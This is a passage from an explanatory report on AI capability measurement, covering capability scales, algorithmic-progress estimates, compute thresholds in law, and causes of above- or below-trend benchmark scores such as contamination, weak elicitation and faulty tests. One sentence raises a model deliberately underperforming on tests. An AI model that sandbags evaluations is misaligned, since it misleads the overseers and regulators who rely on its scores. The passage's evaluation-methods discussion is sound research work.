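The remainder is the part of a capability that size does not explain, and w is the strength of size's effect, which can differ between capabilities. A sigmoid then maps the capabilities to scores, with a floor for lucky guesses and a separate error for each test.

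He compared the methods on 4,395 open models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using their scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. His model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise complexity, and it no longer had the dominant factor that seemed to represent model size. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fit more accurately than the method of Ruan and colleagues.

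The result covers one benchmark's tasks, all multiple-choice, and no commercial models. Many of the leaderboard's entries are modified versions of the same few models, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Parameter count is also a poorer measure of scale than compute. Chinchilla, for example, outscored Gopher with a quarter of the parameters.

Kearns's objection matters more for some claims than for others. The ECI can predict a model's scores well even if it measures several abilities that tend to grow together. But it is a poor basis for claiming that models have a single general ability, or for predicting what a model will do if its developer improves one skill and neglects the rest.

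### Agreement with a scale built from individual tasks

A second scale, built by other people from mostly different data, provides a further check. Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Messier*, collected results for 343 models on 11,891 tasks from 30 benchmarks for AI agents. They fitted a simpler equation to the individual tasks, giving each one its own difficulty but the same slope:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

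They then compared their ranking of models with the ECI's. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated, was 0.84 for the 74 models on both lists. Restricting the comparison to programming gave 0.85 for 56 models, and restricting it to mathematics gave 0.84 for 63. Allowing each task its own slope barely changed the order.

The two scales are not fully independent, because at least six of Messier's benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld (a test of operating a computer), also appear in the data of Ho and colleagues. Strong and weak models are also easy to tell apart on almost any set of tests, which raises the correlation. Still, if one scale reflected only the quirks of Epoch AI's choice of benchmarks, it would be unlikely to agree so well with the other.

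The same collection shows how much a benchmark's difficulty depends on its scoring rule. Each task in HarveyAI-Lab, a set of legal assignments, has many checks. Agents passed every check in only 0.2% of attempts, but they passed 29% of the checks on average. Requiring agents to pass every check would therefore make the benchmark appear much harder on the ECI's scale than scoring them by the share of checks passed. Both rules ranked the agents in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.975, but Krsteski and colleagues tested only five agents on the benchmark.

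### Holding the scale steady with anchor benchmarks

Older estimates can shift whenever evaluators add models or benchmarks and repeat the fit. A new benchmark with few results may be hard to place on the scale, and if it is one of the main links between two generations of models, an error in its estimated difficulty changes the estimated distance between them. Test designers prevent these shifts by choosing anchors, which are questions or whole tests whose difficulty they hold fixed while they estimate everything else.

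In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), researchers from LASR Labs and other institutions did this with individual questions. They estimated the capability of each half-year's models separately but kept each question's difficulty fixed, so that estimates from late 2025 and early 2026 were comparable.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used whole benchmarks as anchors for a scale covering 782 models and 64 benchmarks. An anchor needed at least ten scores from before July 2024 and ten from after, and had to still separate the newer models. Ten benchmarks qualified. Zhu fitted these first, then held their slopes and difficulties fixed while fitting everything else, so that new benchmarks with few results could not distort the link between generations.

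The drawback is that any fault in the anchors affects the whole scale, much as the error in Wedgwood's piece of silver affected every temperature he measured with clay. Zhu tested for one such fault by checking whether models of equal estimated capability did equally well on an anchor regardless of when they came out. They did not on six of the nine anchors that the test could cover. One possible reason is contamination, in which the training data of newer models includes test questions.

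Refitting the scale without those six anchors barely changed the order of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two versions, but it did change the distances between them. Those distances affect Zhu's estimate of how fast the price of a given level of capability was falling. Taking the capability estimates at face value, the price fell by about 59% a year with all ten anchors and by about 32% without the six. A more cautious method, which Zhu had chosen in advance, gave 40% and 29%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

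## Can a capability score be converted into an amount of compute?

GPT-5 scores 1.05 units higher than GPT-4 on the scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks. The unit is arbitrary, so the gap would be easier to interpret as how many times GPT-4's compute it would have taken to reach GPT-5's score with the methods of GPT-4's time. The usual conversion gives about 500 times, but it gives 190 or 6,300 times with other defensible inputs.

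### The return to compute and the quality of the recipe

Ho and colleagues convert scores with the formula

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k is the return to compute within one training recipe, and b is the quality of the recipe. With their average estimate of k, 0.168, multiplying compute by ten adds 0.39 units of capability, and doubling it adds 0.12.

A better recipe has a higher b, which moves the whole line up. If two recipes have the same k, their lines are parallel, and the better one saves the same proportion of compute at every level of capability. To express a difference in capability as a ratio of compute, one solves the formula for compute:

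compute ratio = e^(difference in capability / k)

An improvement in b of 0.3 units is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.3/0.168), or about 6. A model's effective compute is its actual compute multiplied by such a factor.

### Why k has to come from models that share a recipe

Developers have used more compute and better recipes at the same time. If we estimate k from the slope of capability against compute across all models, the estimate therefore includes the effect of both.

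Suppose the true k is 0.168, recipes add 0.30 units a year, and the leading models' compute grows fivefold each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this growth rate for the most compute-intensive models. The extra compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units, so capability rises by 0.57 units a year. A line through this year's leading model and last year's would have a slope of 0.57 / ln 5, or 0.35. An analyst who took this slope for k would attribute the whole gain to compute and none of it to better recipes.

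Real data are less extreme, since developers also release small models, but the problem remains. When Ho and colleagues estimated k from all the models with known compute, they got 0.22, which implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls 2.7-fold a year. When they fitted compute and release date in one regression, they got a fall of about 20-fold a year.

For their main estimate they therefore used only models that share a recipe. They found three such families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The third column below converts the leading models' average gain, 0.55 units a year, into compute. The last column gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, with 95% intervals:

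| Family | k | Compute equivalent of a year's gain | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 21-fold | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 16-fold | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 98-fold | 20-fold (7 to 50) |
| Mean | 0.168 | 26-fold | 6-fold |

The 26-fold figure covers everything that made the leading models better in a year. It is roughly the product of a fivefold rise in actual compute and a sixfold gain from better recipes.

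A low k raises the estimated gain from recipes because it attributes more of the year's progress to recipes and makes each unit of that progress equivalent to more compute. This is why the Llama 3.1 estimate is so much higher than the others. Ho and colleagues could not explain the low k, and they trust it less, but they had no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the mean k would be 0.19 and the year's gain would equal about an 18-fold rise in compute.

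The method also assumes that Meta's k applies to other developers. OpenAI or Google may get more or less from extra compute than Meta does, and outsiders know the compute of too few models to check.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given capability. The name is slightly misleading because it also covers better training data. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed falls by a factor of 6 each year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50 across the three families.

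An earlier study had found slower progress. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023 by their loss on standard collections of text. They started from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and let model size and data both count for more each year:

effective N = N × e^(g × t), effective D = D × e^(h × t)

Here t is time in years, and g and h are the yearly rates of improvement in the use of parameters and data. Since compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate g + h. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year (95% interval about 1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to 3.

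*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives a much higher estimate. It measures capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, it lists the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to their compute against release date. The compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year by the median of the slopes and about 60-fold by a weighted average. MIRI expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

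| Estimate | Models released | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Loss on text | 2.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2023–2025 | Combined capability score | 6-fold |
| MIRI, median | 2023–2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | 16-fold |
| MIRI, weighted average | 2023–2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | 60-fold |

These estimates partly measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pre-training, while benchmark scores also include at least some of the gains from post-training, as well as any points developers get by training for the benchmarks.

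MIRI also set out to measure catch-up, meaning how quickly someone can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger "teacher" model's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The teacher's training made this saving possible, but the 3% figure does not include it. Ho and colleagues excluded the distilled models they could identify from their main estimate. Including them gave a similar result, about fivefold a year, so distillation alone does not explain the gap.

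Some of the gap comes from a few unusual models. At an index score of 45, the estimated compute requirement fell 30,000-fold a year. The trend line for that score starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of training compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with far less about a week later, too soon for algorithmic progress to explain the drop. After a reader objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B were driving the results, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* removed both. The weighted average fell to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold, so the median is the safer figure.

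Direct comparisons of this kind also depend on the chosen score. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an earlier study of image recognition, found that the choice of threshold could change the estimated rate of progress by about a factor of ten. Early models can reach an easy threshold with a little more compute, so algorithms seem to have contributed little. If the threshold is hard, those models may not reach it with any realistic amount of compute, and nearly all the progress seems to come from algorithms.

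The lower estimates also have problems. The 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good recipes at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this biases the result if the amount of compute a developer uses depends on how good its recipe is. If the developers with the best recipes also use the most compute, the fit attributes some of their advantage to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. If developers with poor recipes compensate with extra compute, the fit overestimates algorithmic progress.

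All the estimates above also assume that the saving is the same for small and large models. A new recipe might instead raise k, which would make its line steeper than the old one and the saving larger at higher compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found evidence of this by comparing older and newer designs. The rate in the 2024 study implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over ten years, but the gain could be as little as 20-fold for models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. Most of the progress at larger scales came from the switch to the transformer, which gains more from extra compute than its predecessor. Tadepalli (2026) calculates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the improvements that do not depend on scale amount to only about 9% a year.

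The experiments did not test better data and used no more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the results for large models are extrapolated by five orders of magnitude. Still, if k does rise as recipes improve, no single conversion rate applies to both small and large models, and a figure measured on leading models will overstate how much compute a small developer can save.

Comparing two models with similar training compute avoids most of the statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU. Epoch AI calculates that scores like these imply a two- to fivefold fall each year in the training compute needed to reach a given score. The essay's own best guess, which includes post-training, is a 10-fold fall each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. A fall of several-fold a year is well supported, but the evidence does not settle whether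 it is 3-fold or 20-fold.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Developers and users can also improve a model after its main training, for example by giving it a web browser or by asking it to reason step by step. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare such improvements across benchmarks, where 5 points on one test may mean more than 5 points on another. They converted each into a compute-equivalent gain, which they calculate as follows:

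1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance of the same model with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to match it.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a new prompt adds 6 points on GPQA Diamond, where ten times the compute adds about 12. The compute-equivalent gain is 10^(6/12), or about 3.

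Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took results from other researchers' papers. Most of the enhancements they reviewed had gains above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% of its original training compute, though some made the model up to 100 times more expensive to run. The gains they estimated include:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
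|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times higher |
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | Unchanged |
| Training on human examples and ratings (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | Unchanged |

The 3,900-fold gain in the InstructGPT row is for one skill. InstructGPT's training left many others unchanged, whereas training a model with 3,900 times as much compute would improve it at almost everything. Reports of a compute-equivalent gain should therefore name the benchmark, and gains from different benchmarks cannot be multiplied together.

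Published models also differ in other ways that affect comparisons between them. The figure for Toolformer is based on its beating GPT-3, which was trained with 20 times as much compute. The bound of 20 therefore holds only if GPT-3 used its compute well. But GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens, which is fewer than 2 per parameter, while a well-balanced model has about 20. By the corrected formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, a well-balanced model would have reached GPT-3's loss with about 60% of the compute, which lowers the bound from 20 to about 12. The two models' training data also differed, which may explain some of Toolformer's advantage.

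The gain can also change with the size of the model, as it does for step-by-step reasoning, but Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain only at the scale in the original paper. When an enhancement works by using more compute at answer time, its training-compute equivalent leaves out the extra compute used on every question.

On a combined capability scale, an improvement is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(improvement / k), so uncertainty in k makes the multiplier uncertain too. An enhancement that raises capability by 0.2 units is equivalent to 2.7 times the compute if k is 0.20 and 5.3 times if k is 0.12.

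### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute as a stand-in for capability. The EU AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53 (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

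A fixed threshold corresponds to a different capability each year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP by using 10²⁵ / 6², or about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, two years later. That is less than half of what Chinchilla took in 2022. The answer depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute for the same capability after two years |
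|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10²² FLOP |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP |

The concern is that others will reproduce a known capability below the threshold, so the catch-up rate is the relevant one. This favours the higher estimates, although the evidence for them is weaker.

Post-training improvements widen the gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then uses another 1% of that compute on an enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 10. On the tasks the enhancement helps with, the model performs like one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but its total compute is still below the threshold. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer for later enhancements, with protective measures starting below the level of capability considered dangerous.

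Compute still has practical advantages over any capability score. Developers must plan their compute before training, so they know in advance whether the law will apply and can prepare safety measures before the model exists. Regulators do not have to choose a benchmark or argue about prompts, and a developer cannot lower its compute figure by testing the model badly. Most small developers also fall below the threshold, because few can afford 10²⁵ FLOP.

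Even so, the figure can be disputed, because it depends on which computation is counted. The Act's preamble includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic data as well as pre-training. That covers some of the compute behind a distilled model, but generating a teacher's outputs takes far less compute than training the teacher.

Whether the threshold should fall as algorithms improve depends on the law's aim. If the aim is to catch any model that could, say, help someone make a weapon, the threshold must fall with the compute needed for that capability. The Act, however, defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which keep improving. If the leading models' compute grows fivefold a year, a threshold that follows them would rise from 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two years. A threshold tied to a fixed capability would fall to 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP over the same period,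 lower by a factor of about 900.

The Act does not rely on the threshold alone. The Commission can amend the threshold as technology changes, and the Act names algorithmic improvements as one reason to do so. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, based on criteria that include benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

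Such an argument will probably rest at least partly on test results, and the developer benefits from low scores. Poor elicitation would lower them, so the Commission would need to know how the developer obtained the scores, or run the tests itself.

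## What does it mean when a model scores above or below the trend?

Suppose the trend line predicts 50% on GPQA Diamond for a model's training compute, and the model scores 65%. The residual, the actual score minus the predicted one, is 15 points. If scores are normally distributed around the line with a standard deviation of 6 points, fewer than one model in a hundred will score that far above it by chance. But evaluators tend to look at a model because its score stands out, and among 100 models, the chance that at least one scores that high through luck alone is about 46%.

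Luck is easy to check, because a lucky model will fall back towards the line on new questions of the same kind. If the residual persists, it has some other cause, and the score alone won't reveal which. Different causes leave different patterns across tests, however:

| Cause | Expected pattern | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong compute figure | Residuals in the same direction on every test | Estimate compute another way, for example from the number of chips and the training time |
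| Training on the test task | High scores on tests of one type or format | Fine-tune all models on the same examples, or change the format |
| Contamination | High scores on published questions only | Write new questions of the same kind |
| Weak elicitation | Low scores on tests run with one set-up | Rerun with other software, prompts or token budgets |
| Faulty tests | Strong models all level off below 100% | Have experts inspect both failed and passed tasks |
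| Real advance | High scores on unrelated tests, including new ones | Test in several fields and see whether other developers' models follow |

Scores alone can't show whether a model beat the trend because outsiders underestimated its compute or because its training recipe was more efficient. If outsiders underestimate the compute by a factor of ten, the model will appear to score about 12 points above the trend on GPQA Diamond and 17 points above it on MATH Level 5, based on the slopes Denain found. A training recipe that needs only a tenth of the usual compute would produce the same gaps. An evaluator would need information about the training run to tell which had happened.

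### Training on the test task

A developer can prepare a model for a type of test without showing it any of the questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task and don't consider it cheating. The developers of Qwen 1.5, for instance, mixed examples of instructions and answers into the pre-training text. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 used benchmark results to choose between different mixtures of training data.

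Developers' reports began to mention such practices in late 2023. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore took 56 base models, which had not gone through separate instruction tuning, and compared those trained before November 2023 with those trained after it. They fitted the formula

score = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from random guessing, c is the level of log compute at which scores start to rise, and α is the slope above that level. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Taken at face value, these results mean that developers had learned to get much better performance from the same compute.

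They then fine-tuned every model on the same examples and tested it again, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. This fine-tuning took very little compute compared with pre-training. If the newer models' advantage came from practice at the task, it should disappear once the older models have had the same practice. The gap shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models improved a great deal with fine-tuning, and the newer ones much less.

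To check that the method works when the cause is known, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues created the same kind of gap themselves. They fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals, then gave both groups further fine-tuning:

| Comparison at equal compute | Gap on MMLU (points) | Gap on GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, before fine-tuning | 7.3 | 19.1 |
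| The same, after fine-tuning all of them | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without fine-tuning | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further fine-tuning of both groups | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The artificial gap was about as large as the real one, and the same treatment removed it.

Leaked questions could have helped the newer models too, but they probably don't explain most of the MMLU gap. Memorised answers should help in both of the question formats that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared, yet the newer models had a large lead in only one. In MMLU, the model sees four options and picks one. In the usual versions of HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, it never sees the options side by side, and its answer is the option with the lowest loss. Newer models had almost no advantage on these two tests, but they led by 11 and 12 points when the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format. Putting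 MMLU in the other format cut their lead there from 7 points to less than 1.

MMLU is supposed to test knowledge, so skill at picking from a list distorts its scores. GSM8K is meant to test the ability to work through mathematics problems, so a model that scores 19 points higher is more useful for solving them. Its developer has added a real skill, though one that other developers could easily add too. The original scores are therefore the better guide for someone choosing a model to use without modification. The adjusted scores are better for judging whether developers are getting more out of their compute. They show much slower progress, because the improvement in the best score at each level of compute since November 2023 shrank about sixfold after the adjustment.

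The adjustment also changed when and how suddenly abilities appeared to emerge. Before fine-tuning, the older models' MMLU scores started to rise at about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they started to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 23 times less compute. A straight line against log compute then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. A threshold remained, but much of the apparent suddenness had arisen because only the larger models could handle the format without fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues, who used fine-tuning to forecast such thresholds, also found that it shifted them toward lower compute.

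Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues got similar results when they moved the cut-off date by a few months and when they tested 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. But the newest models in the study date from mid-2024, before reasoning models appeared. Fine-tuning also requires access to a model's parameters or the developer's help, so outside evaluators often cannot apply the adjustment to commercial models.

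### Contamination

If test questions or their answers are in the training data, a model may recall an answer instead of working it out. The most direct check is to write new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty. Researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K in 2024 with a set called GSM1k. Some models scored clearly lower on the new questions, while the leading models of the time did about as well on both sets.

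A model may score lower on the new questions because they are harder, rather than because of contamination. Distinguishing the two requires comparing models. If all of them lose about 5 points, the new set is probably harder. If one loses 12 points while others of similar ability lose 2, that model was probably trained on the old questions or very similar ones. A small drop can also be due to chance. For a model that gets 80% right on two sets of 1,000 questions, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a drop of 3 points is weak evidence for either explanation.

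Testing a model on new questions will not reveal whether it was trained on the test task, because a model trained on hundreds of thousands of school mathematics problems will do well on both GSM8K and a new set of similar problems.

Writing questions is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination in existing scores. They compared two sets of competition problems: MATH-500, which is older than all the models in their sample, and AIME 2025, which became public in February 2025. Models released before then cannot have trained on the AIME questions. If scores on both tests follow sigmoids in log compute, their log-odds should lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against each other, which gives the regression

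logit(AIME score) = α + β × logit(MATH-500 score) + γ × after

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and "after" is 1 for models released after the AIME questions and 0 for the rest. A positive γ means that later models do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores would predict. If γ were 0.3, for example, a model that should have scored 60% would score 67%.

Across 90 models, γ was positive with a p-value of 0.15. Without contamination, a shift at least this large would occur about one time in seven. The estimate is about 1.4 standard errors above zero, so the 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to about 2.4 times the estimate. Zhang and colleagues find no clear evidence of inflated AIME scores, but they do not rule out modest contamination.

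The test could also have missed some contamination. Since γ is an average over all the later models, a few contaminated ones would hardly move it. If one in ten gained a full unit on the logit scale, enough to lift a score from 60% to 80%, γ would rise by only 0.1. If a model had trained on both sets, its inflated MATH-500 score would make its inflated AIME score look normal. The release date is also only a rough guide to what a model was trained on. A developer may have collected the training data months earlier, so the test may count a model as possibly contaminated when it cannot be, which pulls γ towards zero.

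A positive γ can be mistaken for evidence of a leak, too, because a training method that helps more with AIME problems than with MATH-500 problems would also make γ positive.

A third approach is to see whether a model can reproduce the test material. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task, with up to 15 turns to vary its approach. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's ID. This shows that the models had seen those tasks, but not how many points the exposure added to their scores.

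### Weak elicitation

The largest known gap from elicitation is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to learn by playing, without instructions. In September 2026, the benchmark's organisers published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). A harness is the software that passes the test to the model and carries out its replies.

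The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface, and a model remembers only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer built for its own models. For Astra, it keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores came from different reasoning settings, so the full results make a fairer comparison:

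| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At equal effort, the gap between the two harnesses ranges from 36 points at the maximum setting to 80 at the low one. An evaluator using the Standard harness would also conclude that reasoning effort matters a great deal, while one using the other harness would conclude that it hardly matters.

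OpenAI had found the likely reason two months earlier with a previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 7.8%, a puzzling result for a model that had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff read through the model's attempts and found that the harness discarded its private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and summarising the record instead raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra have since confirmed that this kind of change can have a very large effect.

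The case is a useful example of how to diagnose a low score. The first clue was that the score didn't match the model's performance on related tasks. The transcripts then suggested a cause, and a rerun that changed only the suspected settings confirmed it. If the rerun had not helped, OpenAI would have learned less, because some other set-up might still have worked. A low score shows only that a model didn't do the tasks under those conditions, whereas a high score on a sound test shows that it can do them. A model might also underperform deliberately, which would make a low score misleading even with a good set-up.

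An evaluator comparing a model with a trend should use a score obtained in the same way as the scores behind the trend. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower figure came from the Standard harness. When both models used that harness, the difference was 55 points rather than 92.

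The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tests all models with a uniform set-up to keep the comparison fair. This removes one difference between models, but the set-up can still suit some better than others, as the Standard harness shows. Reporting both kinds of score, as ARC Prize now does, lets readers see how much of a residual comes from the set-up.

### Faulty tests

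In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real software bugs, and hidden tests check the fixes. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. The models might have been reaching their limits, or the remaining tasks might have been faulty.

Of the 500 tasks, OpenAI examined 138 that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, mostly tests that rejected correct repairs. One set of tests, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description. Another checked for repairs to three bugs when the description mentioned only one.

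About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. If no model could pass them by legitimate means, the highest possible score would be about 84%, so a best score of 81% is close to the ceiling and the slowdown is weak evidence about the models' abilities. A score of 95% would suggest contamination rather than greater ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Here contamination partly hid the effect of the faulty tests by raising scores that they would otherwise have lowered.

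OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a similar benchmark with 731 public tasks, but later audited it too. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 27.4% of the tasks as broken, while human engineers classed 34.1% as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

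If all of those tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 70%. The best model scored 80.3% partly because some tests accept incomplete repairs. For 9.4% of the tasks, this was the problem the engineers named most often. About 25% of the tasks have other faults, which would limit scores to about 75% if those tasks were impossible. Unless the engineers were too strict, the best model must have passed some of these as well, perhaps by guessing an unstated requirement or by having seen the solution.

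A simple formula shows what the two kinds of fault do to a benchmark. If nobody can pass a share s of the tasks and everybody passes a share l, then

observed score = l + (1 − s − l) × score on sound tasks

With s = 25% and l = 9%, a model that solves 10% of the sound tasks scores 16%, one that solves 50% scores 42%, and one that solves 90% scores 68%. The scores therefore overstate the ability of weak models and understate that of strong ones. The gap between the last two models shrinks from 40 points to 26. An evaluator who fits a sigmoid with a ceiling of 100% to such scores could mistake the flattening for a slowdown in progress.

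The choice of tasks for an audit affects which faults it can find. The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that a strong model often failed, which works well for finding tests that are too strict but poorly for finding ones that are too lenient. Experts also need to review a sample of passing solutions, particularly when a model scores above the trend.

### A real advance

A better general training method should improve results on tests that have little in common. Other causes of a high score have narrower effects. Leaked answers help on the tests that leaked, and practice with a format helps on tests in that format. A developer may also have concentrated on one field, as Ho and colleagues suspected Anthropic had done with programming. These narrower explanations are less plausible when a model scores above the trend in mathematics, puzzle games and computer security at once, especially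 if some of the questions are new or private.

GPT-6 Astra fits this pattern. OpenAI reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of that mathematics benchmark, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. These are OpenAI's own claims, and the ARC-AGI-3 figure comes from the more favourable harness. Scores this close to the maximum also can't show how far above the trend a model is. The 55-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on the Standard harness is better evidence, because ARC Prize tested both models under the same conditions on games it does not publish.

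Two or three high scores are not enough to show that a model is unusually capable if the tests are all well known. The modified Llama 3.2 1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name stood out on both BIG-Bench Hard and MATH Level 5. Zhang and colleagues report that it scored 48% on MATH Level 5, while the next best version of the same small model scored 8%. The two tests cover different skills, but both were on the leaderboard its maker could see.

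Zhang and colleagues are wary of gains that no other version shares. But reproducing a gain takes time, so the first model to use a new method will also be alone above the curve. They draw the curve at the 98th percentile, so one such model has little influence on it. They expect a new kind of recipe to show up later, when more than 2% of the next period's models score above the old curve.

Deleting unusual scores before fitting a trend could permanently hide a real advance. Suppose a new method adds 15 points to every model that uses it, scores have a standard deviation of 6 points around their average, and an evaluator removes every model more than 12 points above the old line. This rule would remove about 70% of the models that use the new method. The remaining ones happened to score low and average only about 8 points above the line, so the evaluator would see roughly half of the true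 gain. If the new method added 25 points, the rule would remove nearly all of the models that use it, and the old trend would still seem to hold.

It is safer to exclude a score only when a separate check has found a problem, such as leaked answers or a broken harness. Evaluators can keep unexplained outliers in the data and publish the trend both with and without them.

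## Can human working time calibrate the scale?

Training compute measures what went into a model, and benchmark scales use units that someone had to choose. Human working time is more familiar, since most people know how a five-minute job differs from a five-hour one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research nonprofit METR, introduced a measure based on working time, called the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

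### From stopwatch to horizon

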